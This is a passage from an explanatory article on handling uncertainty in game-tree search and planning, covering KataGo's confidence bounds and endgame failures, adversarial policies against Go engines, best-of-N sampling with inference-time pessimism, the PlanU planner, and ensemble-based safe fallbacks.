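| b | 150 | 0.58 | 0.024 | 0.53 |
| c | 4 | 0.66 | 0.150 | 0.36 |

The traditional rule picks move a, and the highest average picks move c, based on only four playouts. The confidence bound picks move b, which the engine has examined enough for its estimate to be reliable. The bound therefore lets the engine switch moves sooner than the traditional rule does.

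The open-source engine Leela Zero adopted this rule in version 0.17. Its release notes list the change as an improvement but give no match results. KataGo also uses a confidence bound. Its developers later made the rule smoother and extended it to moves with fewer playouts. The release notes for that version, *New Neural Net Architecture!*, report a "mild strength improvement" at low numbers of playouts, also without match results. It makes sense that the gain would be largest in short searches, because standard errors shrink as playouts accumulate, and the three rules then usually agree.

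### Weighting playouts by their predicted error

KataGo's developers have published better evidence about using uncertainty inside the search. According to the documentation, the network learns from KataGo's games against itself to predict how far its value estimate will be from the average result of searches over roughly the next six turns. The predicted error is low in calm positions, rises when a fight breaks out, and falls once the fight is settled.

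The program gives less weight to playouts with high predicted error. Suppose one playout returns 0.8 with a predicted error of 0.3, and another returns 0.5 with a predicted error of 0.1. The plain average is 0.65. With weights inversely proportional to the predicted errors, the average is about 0.58, closer to the more reliable estimate.

The program also uses these weights in the formula that chooses which move to search. If a move has had 40 playouts and each counts as half, the program treats them as 20, and the move's exploration bonus nearly doubles. The program therefore gives an unreliable estimate less weight in the average but searches that move more.

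When KataGo introduced this weighting, it also began scaling its exploration constant at each position by the standard deviation of the playout values there, so it explores more widely where results vary a lot. The constant, 1.1 in Wu's formula, sets the strength of exploration. If every difference in value between moves doubled, the constant would also have to double for the search to make the same choices.

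Two other changes also use information about errors:

- **Bias correction.** The program groups positions in the tree that arise from the same local sequence of moves. If deeper search shows that the network's first estimates for a group have been too high by 0.20 on average, the program lowers each new estimate in that group by 35% of this, or 0.07. The program thus learns about a shared error during the search itself, without any prior data on such errors.
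- **Optimistic suggestions.** The network learns a second set of move probabilities, mostly from positions where the player soon did much better than the network had predicted. It measures the surprise in units of predicted error. A result 0.3 above the prediction gets almost full weight if the predicted error was 0.1, and little weight if it was 0.3. During play, the search uses these probabilities for both sides, so it examines more moves that might turn out surprisingly well.

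The developers' estimates are in Elo points, a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%.

| Change | Estimated gain in Elo | Expected score against the version without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error-weighted playouts and scaled exploration together | 75 | 61% |
| The same, if the older version's exploration constant is also tuned | 50 | 57% |
| Bias correction | 30 to 60 | 54% to 59% |
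| Optimistic suggestions | 40 to 90 | 56% to 63% |

The second row shows that a third of the apparent gain came from comparing the new method with a badly tuned constant. The remaining 50 points came from two changes made together, so the contribution of predicted error alone is unknown. According to KataGo's release notes, only half the original gain might apply to older or smaller networks, which the developers had not tested.

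These are still some of the most useful results on the subject, because the changes went into software that people use and the network's error estimates take almost no extra time to compute. But the developers tested KataGo against other versions of itself, which share most of its weaknesses, and Elo measures only the average result.

### KataGo against exact solutions

Husna and Müller tested KataGo on endgames for which an exact solver can find every winning move. The solver divides the board into independent regions, analyses each one and combines the results. The hardest positions were 22 problems from a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, along with versions that separate the regions more clearly. White wins each of these by half a point with perfect play. Husna and Müller made easier positions by having the solver play out some of the problems, and took others from simplified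 versions of one large problem.

The table shows how often KataGo chose a correct move with a weak and a strong network, with no search and with 100 playouts.

| Test set | Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 playouts | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 playouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Separated versions | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
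| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified large problem | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

On the hard problems, a better network helped more than a short search did. Husna and Müller then doubled the search limit ten times, up to 102,400 playouts. Results with the weak network kept improving but reached only about 60% on the two hardest sets, while results with the strong network improved at first and then got worse.

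KataGo then played whole endgames against the solver, using the strong network and 500 playouts per move. Starting from the 126 positions in the perfect games, it kept its win 90.8% of the time. This is lower than its 98.3% accuracy on single moves, which it reached with a fifth as many playouts. A game can require several correct moves in a row, and a player with a 98.3% chance of finding each of six such moves has about a 90% chance of finding them all. Starting from the simplified versions of the large problem, KataGo won every match.

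### When every statistic is wrong together

Husna and Müller also ran searches of more than 200,000 playouts on selected failures and recorded the win rate, confidence bound and number of visits for each move. In one problem, the only winning move was K1, on the edge of the board. KataGo's win rates and confidence bounds stayed below 0.4 for every move, so it evaluated a won position as probably lost. After 25,600 playouts, nearly all further visits went to F11, a losing move.

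In another problem, four moves won. After about 1,600 playouts, KataGo switched to P9, one of the four. With more search, P9's value fell and the program switched to C5, which loses. The win rates and confidence bounds of the losing moves stayed high throughout. Husna and Müller conclude that the program could not distinguish winning from losing moves in this position.

A lower confidence bound could not have fixed this. If single playouts have a standard deviation of 0.3, a move with 200,000 playouts has a standard error of about 0.0007, so its confidence bound is almost identical to its average, even if the average is badly wrong. When the network's value estimates are wrong in the same direction for most positions that follow a move, more playouts shrink the standard error without correcting the average.

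The problems are unusual because their designers made them difficult and a single half-point mistake loses the game. Many of KataGo's errors came in long corridors where several moves have nearly equal value, and an ordinary game rarely depends on the difference between them. KataGo's training also rewards winning rather than making the locally best move. In 345 of the simplified positions, one move was clearly the best locally. The strong network with 100 playouts played that move only 73.8% of the time, but it always chose a winning move. The failures are therefore weak evidence of how often KataGo makes mistakes in normal play, but they clearly show that its usual statistics don't reliably reveal its mistakes.

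Errors of this kind also occur in whole games. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues published adversarial policies for Go, which are programs trained to exploit the weaknesses of one opponent. Husna and Müller report that these won over 99% of games against KataGo without search and more than 97% against KataGo with some search. In the best-known attack, KataGo forms a ring of stones that its network wrongly evaluates as safe, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The adversary is otherwise weak enough for human amateurs to beat.

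KataGo plays at a superhuman level against ordinary opponents, so its average result doesn't reveal this weakness. Its learned error estimates may not reveal it either, because KataGo learned them from games against itself. If neither side ever built or attacked such a ring in those games, the network had no examples from which to learn that its value estimates were unreliable there.

Search can also fail to correct a network's error because it never tries the right move. KataGo's documentation shows a position in which an older network gave the correct move a probability of only 0.008%. In Wu's formula, when the program is playing to win, a move with no playouts starts with a value up to 0.2 below that of the current position. With a gap that large, the search will not try the move until its exploration bonus after N playouts, 1.1 × 0.00008 × √N, reaches about 0.2. That takes roughly 5 million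 playouts if the position's value stays the same and the leading move is no better than the average.

### Replacing search with a learned check

One response is to train a separate check on the network's suggestions. *Belief-Guided Decision Making with Uncertainty Gating in the Game of Go* (Yaghoubi, Bastanfard and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for computers too slow for a deep search. The network has one output that suggests moves and another, the belief head, that rates how stable and well understood the position is. When the belief head indicates high risk, a gate suppresses the suggested moves. The designers keep the training signal for move selection from changing the belief head, so that the network can't learn to approve its own suggestions.

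Yaghoubi and colleagues state that the network makes 30% fewer blunders in the endgame and plays at a professional level on modest hardware. The paper reports no win rates and no matches against a program without the gate. It doesn't define a blunder or give the threshold at which the gate acts.

The main evidence offered for the gate is that the network predicted expert moves more accurately when the belief head's error was lower. Both could have improved as training went on, whether or not the gate was useful. The published procedure also trains the network to predict the moves in a collection of games rather than to recognise its own mistakes. A convincing test would compare the same network with the gate on and off, counting both the blunders the gate prevents and the good moves it blocks.

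### Best-of-N sampling

Systems built on language models often choose among answers in a similar way. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to the same request, a second model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. This exposes the system to the optimizer's curse, which gets worse as N grows.

Suppose a model produces three kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Score | True value |
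|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Good | 20% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bad but overrated | 1% | 1.0 | 0 |

The system returns a bad answer whenever its sample contains one. A few more samples help, because they make it likely that there is a good answer to choose, but many more are harmful:

| Number of answers, N | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the answer returned | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
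| Average true value of the answer returned | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The score keeps rising while the true value collapses, so a developer who watched only the score would choose the worst setting.

Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025 that they call inference-time pessimism. Instead of taking the highest score, the system draws an answer at random with probability proportional to

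(the model's own probability of the answer) × max(0, score − λ),

where λ is a threshold that depends on how cautious the system should be. It can do this by sampling answers from the model and accepting each with a probability that rises with its score. With λ = 0.5, the overrated answers in the example get a weight of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and the good ones 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08. The system then returns a bad answer about 6% of the time, and the average true value is 0.85, higher than best-of-N achieves with any N.

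Like a quantilizer, the method keeps an answer that the model rarely writes fairly rare, even if its score is very high. Huang and colleagues proved that with a suitable degree of caution, extra samples do not make the result worse. But with λ = 0.89, the difference between scores of 0.9 and 1.0 matters again, the system returns a bad answer 35% of the time, and the average value falls to 0.58. Choosing λ well requires some idea of how often the scoring model makes large mistakes.

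A system can also score unfinished answers or plans and continue only those that look promising. This saves computation on hopeless attempts, but the system must then select at every step instead of once at the end. If a scoring error has a 5% chance of eliminating every good continuation at each step, an eight-step plan has about a 34% chance of losing them all at some step.

### PlanU and language-model planning

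*PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with Monte Carlo tree search for tasks in which actions sometimes fail. For each action, it stores a set of quantiles that describe the whole range of rewards that might follow, whereas earlier systems of this type store an average. Each quantile shifts slightly after every trial. A result above the 90% quantile raises it nine times as much as a result below lowers it, so it tends to settle where about a tenth of the results are higher.

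Before any trials, PlanU sets all of an action's quantiles to the probability that the language model assigns to the words describing that action. If the description consists of three fragments with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, each quantile starts at their product, 0.36. This uses the model's common-sense knowledge as a rough prior, but actions with longer descriptions tend to start lower, regardless of how good they are.

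PlanU decides what to try next by adding a bonus that is larger in unfamiliar states and smaller for actions it has tried often. It measures familiarity with two small neural networks. One is random and fixed, and the other learns to imitate it on states the agent has visited. A large difference between their outputs suggests that the state is new.

By default, PlanU scores an action by the mean of its quantiles plus this bonus. Two actions with the same mean but different spreads therefore get the same value, so the default method doesn't penalize variable outcomes.

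In a simple investment task, PlanU avoids an error made by RAP, an earlier tree-search method. Stock A always earns 0.9, while stock B earns 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. RAP samples the language model's prediction of an action's outcome several times and keeps only the most frequent one, so it values B at 1 and chooses it, for an average profit of 0.6. PlanU estimates B's average value at 0.6 and chooses A. Prompting RAP to consider uncertainty did not solve the problem. But any method that averaged over both outcomes would also choose A, so this result does not require a full distribution.

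The largest test used 401 block-stacking tasks from Blocksworld. Deng and colleagues made each action fail 20% of the time. Combining their results for tasks of different lengths, in proportion to the number of tasks, gives these success rates:

| Language model | Step-by-step prompting | RAP | RAP with reward distributions | RAP with epistemic uncertainty | PlanU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15% | 24% | 36% | 36% | 52% |
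| Llama3.1-8B | 13% | 35% | 41% | 43% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15% | 37% | 43% | 45% | 48% |

The two modified versions of RAP are the most informative comparison because they replace only its search and keep the rest of the system. Both improved on RAP with all three models, by 5 to 12 percentage points. PlanU did better still, but its lead over the better modified version ranged from 16 points with Mistral to 3 with the DeepSeek model. With the DeepSeek model, PlanU and plain RAP both succeeded on 19.6% of the longest tasks.

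Deng and colleagues also tested PlanU on two tasks closer to everyday use. In TravelPlanner, the agent planned 45 trips in which simulated flights and trains could be late. In WebShop, it looked for 10 products in a simulated online shop where slow connections made some actions fail. The baseline, LATS, is another tree-search method, in which the language model also reflects on its failures.

| | Step-by-step prompting | RAP | LATS | PlanU |
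|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner: completion rate | 15.6% | 22.2% | 23.4% | 37.8% |
| TravelPlanner: constraint satisfaction rate | 2.2% | 4.4% | 8.9% | 22.2% |
| WebShop: requested features found | 46% | 41% | 57% | 73% |
| WebShop: requests fully met | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The shopping test used very few tasks, and PlanU's lead over LATS was two products out of ten. Deng and colleagues also tested two altered versions of PlanU, one that replaced the quantiles with an average and one that replaced the novelty bonus with the usual UCT bonus. In a simulated kitchen, neither version found the best way to make a tomato and lettuce salad. In a household task, both eventually succeeded but learned more slowly than the full PlanU. Since the default score uses only the mean of the quantiles, the quantiles probably helped by changing how the search learned from its trials, rather than by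 making it avoid risky actions.

These experiments measure average success, and most of them give the agent few chances to make a severe error. A failed action in Blocksworld or the simulated kitchen leaves everything as it was, so the agent can try again. PlanU also takes the next state from the environment itself during each practice trial, which is possible because a benchmark can be reset after every trial. An agent spending a customer's money can't buy an item fifty times to find out how often the order fails, so it would need an accurate simulator.

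The best evidence that PlanU is robust comes from a test in which Deng and colleagues shuffled the prompt's sentences or added irrelevant details. PlanU learned only slightly more slowly. This measures robustness to unfamiliar wording, but not to errors in the model's value estimates.

### Falling back to a safe action

Physical agents often have an action that is rarely best but seldom disastrous, such as slowing down. An agent can train several networks to estimate values and take the safe action when they disagree too much. Carl-Johan Hoel, Krister Wolff and Leo Laine tested this in simulated highway driving in 2020. They added a fixed random function to each network's output, as Diaz-Bone and colleagues later did. The networks disagreed more when the car met traffic very unlike what it had trained on, and the agent then chose a safe action instead of its usual one.

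A fallback reduces performance whenever it replaces a good action. Suppose a car makes 100,000 decisions, of which 2,000 are in unfamiliar situations. Without a fallback, it makes a severe error in 5% of the unfamiliar cases and 0.01% of the familiar ones, about 110 in all. The networks disagree enough to trigger the fallback in 80% of the unfamiliar cases and 3% of the familiar ones. If disagreement is unrelated to whether the car would have made an error within each group, and the safe action really is safe, the results are:

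| | No fallback | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | 110 | 30 |
| Decisions replaced by the safe action | 0 | 4,540 |
| Replacements that prevented a severe error | – | 80 |

The car gives up its preferred action about 57 times for every severe error it prevents. This is worthwhile if a severe error is more than 57 times as bad as an unnecessary slowdown, which is true of a collision but may not be true of a robot dropping a parcel. The rule lowers both the average speed and the rate of severe errors, so it would look like a failure if judged only by average journey time.

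The 20 severe errors that remain in unfamiliar situations occur where the networks agree on a wrong value. Lowering the disagreement threshold would catch some of them but cause more interruptions. But if all the networks learned from the same examples, they may be wrong in the same way, as KataGo's playouts are, and no threshold will separate those cases from the ones in which the networks are right.

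A language-model agent could use a similar rule to decide whether to ask the user before it sends a payment or deletes a file. It wouldn't need well-calibrated probabilities, only a signal that is usually higher before a mistake than before a correct action. Outsiders can't easily tell whether deployed agents work this way. The developers of Leela Zero and KataGo publish the rules their engines use to choose moves, and KataGo's developers also publish estimates of how much some of those rules help. No comparable public account seems to exist for a deployed language-model agent that chooses actions by a confidence bound or by disagreement among value estimates.
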